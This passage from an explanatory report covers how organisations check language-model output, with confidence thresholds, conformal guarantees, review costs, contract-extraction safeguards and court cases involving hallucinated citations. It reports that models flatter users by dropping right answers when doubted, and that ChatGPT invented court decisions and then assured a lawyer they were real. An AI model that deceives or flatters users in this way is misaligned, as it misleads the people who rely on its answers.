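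Explanations from the model seem less promising. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment on diagnosis from images in which written explanations from a language model raised participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Participants often became more confident either way. In an older study with no language model, explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions. The clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

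A model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, so a reviewer gains more from seeing the evidence than from reading the model's argument. For an extracted figure, that means seeing the source page with the table's heading, units and column dates visible. For summaries of witness testimony, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer which facts the summary omits and which claims the testimony doesn't support. The reviewer still depends on the software to find these errors, and models are poor at finding omissions.

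Training alone is also a weak safeguard. The physicians in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials had training in AI, but wrong advice still misled many of them in the first trial. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Reviewers trained on real errors from the tool they use, such as figures from the wrong financial year, would at least know what to look for. No trial with lawyers or analysts has yet shown how much difference such training makes.

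### Checking without a reviewer

Someone who uses a model alone has to be both author and reviewer. They can start by choosing questions whose answers are easy to check, and by asking the model to quote the source passage and give its location. They can then read the passage in the document itself, since the model's quotation may be wrong or incomplete. For a figure from a table, they should also read the table's heading and the column label. For a rule about tax or pensions, they need the current official page for their own country.

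A word search can reveal some omissions. In the supply contract described earlier, searching for "clause 9", "liability" and "notwithstanding" would probably lead to the exception in clause 14. The search may miss an exception that uses different words. If missing an exception would be costly, the user has to read the whole contract or pay someone to do so.

Checking a calculation by a different method is better than repeating the same one. For example, a reviewer can check a figure for group revenue by adding up the segments, and applying a growth rate to last year's revenue should give this year's. Asking again in a new conversation, or asking another company's model, can also expose an error if the answers differ, though matching answers are weaker evidence that the result is right.

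Many users check an answer by asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation. The model then replies from the same document and its earlier answer, with no new evidence, and nothing makes it reread the relevant clause. It may repeat a wrong answer more emphatically. It may also abandon a right one, because the question suggests that the user has doubts and, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes, models tend to validate their users.

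A reassuring reply would be useful only if models gave it much more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, when asked if it is sure, says "yes" after 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A "yes" then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 90% to 90.5%.

These rates are invented, but models can certainly be sure of wrong answers about contracts. John and colleagues put 60 questions on Indian contract law to three AI tools in early 2026 and asked for a confidence score with each verdict. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 on 19 questions, Perplexity on nine and ChatGPT on four. (The prompt told the tools to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.)

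A more specific request can help a little. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research papers with planted errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number of errors the models detected, though they had found very few without it. Someone worried about the liability limit could ask the model to quote every passage that mentions liability, then read those passages in the contract.

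## Deciding which answers to use, check or withhold

Few organisations can check every answer carefully, so they have to decide which to use as they are, which to have a person check and which to withhold. If each answer has a confidence score, they can set a threshold, use the answers that pass it, and review or withhold the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction.

### Coverage and the error rate

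Coverage is the share of cases in which the model's answer goes out without review. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among those answers, but it also lowers coverage. Suppose a model looks up the notice period in 1,000 contracts and gets 100 wrong.

| Threshold | Answers used without review | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
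| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The first 200 contracts sent to a person contain 60 errors, nearly one for every three contracts. The next 300 contain 30, or one for every ten, so the person has to read more contracts to find each error.

A stricter confidence threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, points out that the effect depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The score also has to cover the output the firm will use. A system can give every digit in an amount a high score and still put the amount in the wrong column.

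Some targets require a firm to withhold many answers however good the score is. If a share μ of all answers is wrong, and at most a share α of the accepted answers may be wrong, the firm must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. This is the share it would withhold with a perfect score, which would remove only wrong answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before trying any method. For the notice periods, a 5% target means withholding at least 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3%, or 53 contracts. With the imperfect score in the table, it took 200.

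### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an answer depends on the chance q that it is wrong, the chance r that review catches the error, the loss L if someone uses the wrong answer, and the cost k of the review. The expected costs are

without review: q × L

with review: k + q × (1 − r) × L

Review is cheaper when q × r × L is greater than k. Lonkar derives an equivalent rule.

If a review costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, and an error costs $5,000, review saves money on average when q is above 20 / (0.6 × 5,000), or about 0.7%. In the imaginary set of 2,000 contracts, 1.5% of the values were wrong, so a $20 review would prevent an average loss of $45. If reviewers missed two thirds of errors, as the physicians did with AI-drafted replies, the break-even point would rise to 1.2%.

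The loss from an error matters as much as its probability. If a wrong contract title costs only $100 to correct, checking titles doesn't save money unless more than a third of them are wrong. Using one confidence threshold for every field would therefore lead to too many checks on titles or too few on notice periods.

Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose they do this to one right answer in 200, and each such change also costs $5,000. The break-even point then rises from 0.7% to about 1.5%, so checking the contract values would barely pay.

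The rule needs a well-calibrated probability for q, not just a score that ranks answers well.

When reviewers don't have time for every worthwhile check, it makes sense to start with the checks that prevent the most loss for the time they take. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them with planted errors. They ranked one queue only by how likely each answer was to be wrong, and the other also by how serious the error was and how easily a reviewer could fix it.

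With time to review only 144 answers from either queue, nearly all the answers reviewed would be wrong, and about 60% of the errors would remain unreviewed. But the source evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors in the first queue and about 102 in the second. The second queue had more correctable errors because it favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, but it left more of the serious errors unreviewed. No people took part, and the researchers assigned the severity and ease of repair themselves. They also gave no credit for withholding an answer that nobody could repair, though withholding it would often be sensible.

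### What triage leaves behind

Reviewing only the most suspicious answers can leave many errors, even when they are chosen well. In the earlier example from *Confidently Wrong*, a probe flagged the most suspicious of 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B. The table extends that example to smaller and larger reviews.

| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate among unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
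| 0 | 0 | 301 | 30% |
| 100 | 81 | 220 | 24% |
| 200 | 135 | 166 | 21% |
| 300 | 175 | 126 | 18% |

These figures assume that reviewers correct every error in the answers they review. If they catch only 60% of the errors in the first 200 answers, about 220 errors remain in total.

Under the review rule, the other 800 answers also need checking. At an error rate of 21%, a $20 check prevents an expected loss of about $620 if each error costs $5,000. Leaving these answers unchecked would make sense only if the average error cost less than about $160.

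Triage works better when errors are rare. If only 15 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a review of 200 could in principle find them all. If it found 45% of them, as the probe did here, about eight errors would remain among the other 800 answers, or 1%. But a ranking that works on one model's frequent errors may not work as well on another's rare ones, so the firm would have to test it.

### Scoring answers from outside the model

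Most customers of commercial models can't use a probe because they have no access to the model's activations. As an alternative, Hayes, Pal and colleagues trained a small separate model to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right (*Pinocchio*, September 2026). The estimate takes about a tenth of a second and doesn't require running the original model again.

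Pinocchio was trained on 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. On 1,953 new answers, it had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on 13 models outside its training data and was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra.

Part of Pinocchio's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones comes from recognising difficult questions. Hayes and colleagues removed the effect of difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The AUROC was still 0.726, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so Pinocchio also uses the content of the answer.

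On unfamiliar models, Pinocchio's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. For four of these models, its estimates differed from actual accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average. Adjusting the estimates with 100 marked answers reduced the gap to between 6 and 8 points. Pinocchio also did better when it was given the benchmark each question came from, but a firm's own questions have no such label.

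A more serious limit for contract work is that Pinocchio reads only the first 1,500 characters of the question and the first 800 of the answer. If a lawyer pastes in a contract, Pinocchio receives perhaps the first half page. It can estimate whether the answer resembles correct answers in its training data, but it can't compare the answer with a later clause in the contract.

Pinocchio's scores allowed only low coverage on these hard benchmarks. For three of the models, between 14% and 21% of the answers could be used without review at an error rate of at most 5%. People would have to review about 79% of the answers to reach 95% accuracy.

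Hayes and colleagues illustrate tiered review with 1,930 answers that stand in for an investment firm's questions. The costs per answer are assumptions.

| Tier | Share of answers | Accuracy | Who reviews | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 30% | 95.3% | Nobody | $0.50 |
| Yellow | 11% | 72.9% | Junior analyst | $20 |
| Red | 59% | 12.1% | Senior analyst | $50 |

Sending every answer to a senior analyst would cost $96,500, and the tiers reduce this to $60,244. But no analysts took part, and the researchers assumed that a junior analyst is right 75% of the time. They acknowledge that they measured no human baseline. The illustration therefore can't show how many errors either kind of analyst would catch, or whether the firm would do better without the model.

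The calculation also leaves out the cost of errors. The green tier contains 27 wrong answers, and at $5,000 each they would cost $135,000, far more than the $36,256 saved. If reviewers also caught 60% of errors, a $50 review of a green answer would prevent an expected loss of about $140, so the firm should review the green tier too.

The answers came from general tests of science, mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, not from financial work. Pinocchio's AUROC on them was 0.952, much higher than in the main test. The paper lists only about 905 held-out answers for the same benchmarks, and it's unclear where the others came from. If some were training examples, the results would look better than they should.

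### What conformal methods guarantee

A firm can choose a threshold by trying several on past answers, but the error rate may be higher on new answers. Kotte found that thresholds chosen by rules of thumb like this missed their target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Conformal methods also use past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, but set the threshold so that a statistical guarantee holds.

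The best-known kind returns a set of possible answers. Suppose a model classifies clauses by scoring how badly each category fits. The firm takes 99 clauses whose correct categories it knows and ranks the scores of those categories from lowest to highest. The 90th score becomes the cutoff. For a new clause, the method returns every category that scores at or below the cutoff.

If the new clause comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct category is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set therefore contains the correct category at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets are larger.

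The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so more than 10% of the answers a firm uses could be wrong. Suppose the firm processes 1,000 clauses and uses an answer only when the set has a single category, which happens 400 times. The guarantee allows about 100 sets to miss the right category, and all 100 could be among those 400. A quarter of the answers the firm uses would then be wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes guarantees about sets from guarantees about accepted answers.

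Other methods directly control the error rate among accepted answers. In Kotte's version, the firm starts with a very strict threshold and counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass. It then calculates an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The firm repeats this with looser and looser thresholds, and stops the first time the limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the firm wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. One threshold accepts 200 calibration answers, four of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. The next threshold accepts 220 answers, six of them wrong. The observed rate is 2.7%, but the upper limit is about 5.3%, so the firm keeps the previous threshold.

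The margin is very wide when there are few calibration cases. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one of 28 accepted items was bad, which put the upper limit on the rate of bad items at 16%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applied these methods to language models and kept the error rate among accepted answers within the chosen limit on both multiple-choice and open questions. Its method mostly failed to find a usable threshold when the limit was very strict, especially if the model was often wrong or the score was weak. Kotte tested six open models on tasks that included extracting names and answering factual questions. At strict targets, the most successful method found a threshold it could certify in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

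### Averages and changing cases

A conformal guarantee applies to the average error rate over many cases. If a firm uses 1,000 answers and 5% are wrong, all 50 errors could be in answers about 200 loan agreements, with none in answers about 800 simple supply contracts. The guarantee would hold, but a lawyer with a loan agreement would have a one in four chance of getting a wrong answer.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with three small models and a 10% limit on errors. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, using a single threshold let the error rate exceed the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group prevented this on the easier of two benchmarks, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. Even separate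 thresholds can limit only the average error rate within each group, so they don't guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 attempts. A firm that calibrates on supply contracts and then starts reviewing loan agreements could have the same problem.

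A change in how the model runs can be enough to make conformal prediction miss its target. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and eight small models the same but changed the temperature or the numerical precision of the models' weights. On one benchmark, answer sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time on average. In the worst pairing of settings, the average was 51%. The loss was much smaller on some other benchmarks, and they found no simple way to predict it. A customer may not know when a provider has changed such settings.

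Some methods try to allow for these changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one. When the subject changed, its sets contained the right answer more often than standard sets did. Kotte also tested a monitor that is given the right answer after each case. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it could have warned a firm that the guarantee no longer held. But someone has to supply those right answers by continuing to check cases that the threshold would have let through.

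### Why rare errors are hard to measure

Checking a random sample of accepted answers shows whether the error rate is still acceptable, but confirming a low rate takes a large sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n checks without an error, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/n.

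If 100 checks find no errors, a firm can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the rule's use in medicine, where a treatment with no complications so far may still be risky. To show that the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 checks without an error, or 2,995 by Lonkar's exact calculation. At $20 each, 3,000 checks would cost $60,000.

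Several things raise the number:

- **An error turns up.** With one error in the sample, the limit is about 4.7/n, so the firm needs about 4,700 checks.
- **The checkers miss errors.** If they catch only 60%, a clean result puts the limit at 5/n, and the firm needs 5,000 checks.
- **The cases are related.** Lonkar warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as independent, because one misread layout can affect them all.
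- **The firm wants a limit for each field.** To certify 12 fields together with 95% confidence, it needs about 5,500 clean checks of each.

If the company with 2,000 contracts checked the notice period in every one and found no error, it would know that those 2,000 values were right, apart from any errors the checkers had missed. For similar future contracts, it could claim only that the error rate is below about 0.15%.

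The sample also has to come from the answers that the firm uses without review, because reviewers who see only suspicious answers learn nothing about the errors that passed the threshold.

### The cost of too much caution

A firm can always reduce errors by withholding more answers, but withholding every answer prevents errors only by making the system useless. On the harder benchmark in Salem and colleagues' study, the group thresholds led at least one model to withhold everything.

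When nobody is available to review an answer, refusing it means losing its value if it was right. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one costs L, and the probability that the answer is wrong is q. Refusing is better when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × V, or equivalently when q is above V / (V + L). If a wrong answer costs $5,000 and a right one is worth $100, the user should refuse when the chance of error is above about 2%. If a right answer is worth $1,000, perhaps because a deal depends on a quick reply, the threshold rises to about 17%. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) traces the idea of an explicit penalty for refusing to Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008).

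Reviewers may become less careful if they are sent too many answers that turn out to be right. Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of the wrong values in the 2,000 contracts and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 288 wrong values and 2,364 right ones, so reviewers find about one error for every nine flags. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, concludes that checking with language models is useful mainly where errors are common or where people filter out the false alarms afterwards.

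Reviewers' time also limits the choice of threshold. If a threshold sends 300 answers a week to a team that can read 200, 1,000 will be waiting after ten weeks, and the team will be under pressure to approve them quickly. Lonkar proposes choosing a threshold that meets both the limit on errors and the limit on review time. If no threshold meets both, the system isn't ready to work unattended on that task. The firm can then hire more reviewers, find a better score or give the model easier work, but it shouldn't loosen the error limit after seeing the test results.

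## Arranging the work so that errors are caught and corrected

A confidence threshold only determines which answers a person sees. A firm can also set up the task so the model makes fewer errors, add checks that don't depend on a confidence score, and make the remaining errors easier to undo. Suppose the company with 2,000 supplier contracts wants the model to extract 12 items from each, including the notice period, the liability limit and the payment schedule. Staff will use the results to pay suppliers and to decide which contracts to renew. At 98.5% accuracy, about 360 of the 24,000 values would be wrong.

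No published experiment seems to have tested all of the following measures together on contracts. The case for them rests mainly on the kinds of errors models make.

### Extracting terms from a supplier contract

One of the contracts covers three years of office cleaning. Its payment schedule sets a starting fee of £48,000 a year, paid quarterly and rising by 3% each year. An amendment at the back of the file raises the starting fee to £54,000.

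The company first narrows the task. A request to summarise the contract would leave the model to decide what matters, so the company asks for 12 named fields, each with a definition and a unit. For example, it defines "notice period" as "the number of days' notice the customer must give to end the contract without a reason". The company also lets the model answer "not found" or "conflicting terms". A precise definition makes some errors less likely, such as reporting the supplier's notice period instead of the customer's, but the model can still misread the right clause. Open questions, such as whether a clause is unfavourable, go to a lawyer.

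For each value, the model also has to copy the passage it relied on. An ordinary program searches the contract for that passage and checks that it contains the number in the answer. If the model invents a late-payment charge, the program can't find the passage. If the model quotes "90 days" but reports 60, the numbers don't match. But the program can't check whether the passage is the right one. If the model quotes the £48,000 from the original schedule, the answer passes because the quotation is genuine, even though the amendment has replaced that figure.

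The model extracts the starting fee, the yearly increase and the number of instalments, and ordinary code calculates the payments. From the original schedule, the code would calculate £12,000 a quarter in the first year, £12,360 in the second and £12,730.80 in the third, or £148,363.20 in total. This removes arithmetic errors, but the payments will still be wrong if the model extracts the wrong fee. Models now make few arithmetic errors, so the measure would probably prevent few failures, but it takes very little effort and gives the next check exact figures to work with.

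Contracts often state the same fact in more than one way. The 12 instalments should add up to the total in the contract, and the start date plus the term should give the end date. A missing instalment or a figure in the wrong units will usually fail one of these checks, but they don't catch an error that affects both sides equally. For example, the instalments in the original cleaning schedule add up to the original total, although both are out of date.

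Checking against a record from outside the contract is a better test. The cleaning company's recent invoices are for £13,500 a quarter, not £12,000, and someone looking into the difference would find the amendment. Even this check would fail if the supplier had forgotten to increase the amount it invoiced.

To expose omissions, the program requires the model to fill in every field, and it sends the contract to a person if any answer is "not found". For the liability limit, the model must also list every other passage that refers to the limit or to its clause number, so that it can report an exception that appears several pages later. Nobody may notice a missing item if the program has no field for it, such as a most-favoured-nation clause. The model may also fill a field with the wrong clause, which this check doesn't catch because the field isn't empty.

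### Delays, approvals and manual work

Some errors will pass all of these checks, so the company keeps hard-to-undo steps separate from the extraction. Extracted values go into a draft table first. The payment system accepts a new schedule only after a named person has approved it, and the company holds the first payment for three days. A lawyer reads the whole contract before the company sends a termination letter, which it may not be able to withdraw.

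Delaying a payment gives a supplier or a colleague time to notice an error before the money is gone. People grow careless when they have too much to approve, so the company asks for confirmation only where a mistake would be expensive.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a case in which a draft got past this kind of barrier. A federal court in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted legislation and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the official record. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

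Staff also need a way to do the work without the model, in case the provider has an outage or an audit finds too many errors. If two people can each process ten contracts a day, all 2,000 would take them 100 working days. The company therefore decides in advance which contracts come first, such as those with large payments or a renewal date in the next two months. Staff process a few contracts by hand each month to stay in practice. They will still make some mistakes when working by hand, though they avoid the model's errors.

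### Why checks must fail on different cases

Suppose an automatic check catches 50% of the errors and a human reviewer catches 60%. If the two are independent, the reviewer misses 40% of the errors that the check missed, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all errors remain. If the check catches only errors that the reviewer would also have caught, 40% remain, as with the reviewer alone. The table applies these rates to the 360 errors and adds the best possible case.

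| How the checks overlap | Both catch | Only the program catches | Only the reviewer catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 108 | 72 | 108 | 72 |
| The program catches only what the reviewer would | 180 | 0 | 36 | 144 |
| As little as possible | 36 | 144 | 180 | 0 |

The company can't work out the number of missed errors from the two checks alone. A common way to estimate the total number of errors is to multiply the two checks' counts and divide by the number of errors both checks caught. When the checks are independent, this gives 180 × 216 / 108 = 360, which is correct. When the program catches only errors that the reviewer also catches, it gives 180 × 216 / 180 = 216. The checks have found 216 errors between them, so the company would conclude that none were left, when there were 144.

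Checks can fail together because they use the same input. Suppose a company scans a paper contract and the text-conversion software misreads "90 days" as "30 days". The model reads the converted text and reports 30. A program that checks the model's answer searches the same text, finds the passage and approves the value. A reviewer who looks at the scanned page can see that it says 90.

Two steps can also fail together because the same model does both. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, since experiments have found that such agents often fail on the same cases. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk spotted invented quotations in a brief that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without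 reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

Two people can also miss the same error. If a junior lawyer expects a partner to check the citations, and the partner assumes the junior has already done it, perhaps nobody checks them. This is less likely if each reviewer has a different job. For example, one could compare the fees with the invoices while the other reads the contract for exceptions.

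### Which checks failed in documented cases

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a column for Korean companies, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, was told that they were and that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis had them, and did not check. A search for the case names would have exposed the problem within minutes.

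Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases when the court and the airline's lawyers challenged them, and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

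Deloitte Australia's errors came from work that looked clerical. The government had hired the firm to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its team had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had supplied a full list of sources. It reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

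Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the false references in Deloitte's report and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A journalist's questions, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released with its letters to Deloitte, show why one kind of check would not have been enough. The report cited two books that did not exist, as their supposed author confirmed. A catalogue search would have caught those. The report also cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a principle of software design. The journalist objected that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would not have fixed that problem, which someone could find only by reading the article.

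The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors, and asked for the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a second review, and the firm maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The corrected report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), came out in October 2025, and a version with further corrections replaced it in February 2026.

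Two safeguards failed to keep AI errors out of a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm. The firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026, and nine days later it admitted in a letter to the court that the motion contained AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm requires its lawyers to complete training before they can use AI tools, and in that training it tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed this policy, and the firm's ordinary review of citations also missed the errors.

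Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. They told the court that it misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell's list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections fix wrong details about real decisions. One citation gave volume 503 and the year 2014 for a 2016 decision in volume 543. The firm said people were at least partly responsible for some of the errors.

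Sullivan & Cromwell did not explain why the citation review failed, so it is unclear whether the reviewers looked up each case. The firm could require the author to attach a copy of each cited page before anyone can file the document. An invented case would then stop the filing, although a lawyer could still misdescribe a real one.

Opposing lawyers are a strong check because they gain from finding errors, but they see the document only after the damage has begun. They can also make AI errors themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* quotes the legal writer David Lat, who points out that Boies Schiller had made one the year before.

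The Air Canada case involved no draft for anyone to review. A chatbot answers customers directly, so nobody reads a reply before the customer does. The airline's website stated the correct rule on bereavement fares, and an automatic comparison with that page might have caught the error. A simpler safeguard would be to have the chatbot show the official text instead of describing the rule in its own words. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as 정 recounts, but the tribunal did not accept this. (The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a language model of the modern kind.)

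Pan and colleagues classify the Deloitte and Air Canada incidents as mainly failures of a technical component. The errors began there, but they reached the public because nobody had checked the output against a source that was easy to find.

### How many court cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The unfinished fourth quarter had 117. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

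The count includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives reasons to think the true number is much higher. Courts probably miss many invented citations, and don't mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings the main legal databases don't carry. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as people report older decisions.

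The cases also differ widely. In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo or small practices. Large firms may check more carefully, but they are a small minority of all law firms, so the 90% figure doesn't show that they do.

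None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. They are even less informative about contracts, because an opposing lawyer can look up a citation and has a reason to, whereas a company may not discover a missed exception for years, if ever.

### Audits, retests and corrections

The company can't rely on an opponent or a journalist to find its errors, so it has to look for them itself. Each month, an auditor takes 100 random values that passed every check and extracts them again from the original contracts. The auditor doesn't see the model's answers first, because the model's quotation might lead the auditor to the same wrong clause.

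If the auditor checks 1,200 values over a year and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 0.25%, by the rule of three. This holds only if the auditor misses nothing and the model, the instructions and the kinds of contract stay the same. The company also decides in advance what audit result would stop the work. For example, if the auditor finds three errors in one field, staff might go back to extracting that field by hand until someone finds the cause.

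Pan and colleagues also call for new tests when policies, skills or workflows change, because evidence from the old set-up may no longer hold. The company keeps 200 contracts with known answers for these tests. Suppose the old model gets 36 of their 2,400 values wrong and a new one gets 30 wrong. The new model makes fewer errors, but 18 of its 30 may be on values that the old one got right. The staff developed their habits and checks around the old errors, so they need to see the 18 new ones before the switch, especially if most are in the same field.

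When an audit finds an error, a log lets staff find others like it. For each value, the log records the version of the contract, the model and the prompt, the date, the quoted passage, the result of each check, who approved the value and which systems received it. 정 recommends a similar record because a company in a dispute needs documents to show that it checked.

Suppose an audit in May reveals that the model has been reading "30 days" as 30 working days, so the company has been paying some suppliers about two weeks late. The automatic check missed the error because the quoted passages contained the number 30. Staff search the log for payment terms and find 140 contracts with the same error, including 60 under which the company has already paid late. Without the log, they would have to reopen all 2,000 contracts.

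Staff have to correct the 140 values and their copies in the payment system and the cash forecast, pay any interest due, and tell the 60 suppliers what happened. They also add the contracts to the test set and change the program to compare units as well as numbers.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an American court rejected an incomplete correction. According to Vaquill, lawyers had deleted invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. A company would make a similar mistake if it corrected a supplier's fee but did not reconsider its decision to renew the contract, which was based on the wrong fee.

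### What courts and regulators require

In the United States, the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced it. The American Bar Association's formal opinion on generative AI, which Vaquill quotes, requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on using the technology. How much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is professional guidance, not a court rule, and it does not specify how many citations to check.

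Courts differ in what they require for filings. Florida changed its rules in 2026 to require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

Using a specialist product doesn't remove the duty to check for errors. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers, and the appeals court held in April 2026 that such tools still carry a risk of errors. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, legal research systems that search for documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

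Courts also expect lawyers to disclose errors promptly. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and explain its source. Vaquill reports that the judges might have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected their filing.

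Lawyers' failures can harm their clients. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* describes a New York lawyer who kept filing false citations after warnings from the judge. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost the case without a decision on the merits.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Those rules require firms to supervise their business, so a broker is still responsible for the output of a model it uses.

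The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but has no entry for extracting terms from supplier contracts. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit assessment. A lender therefore needs to check the current date.

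### Whether checking removes the savings

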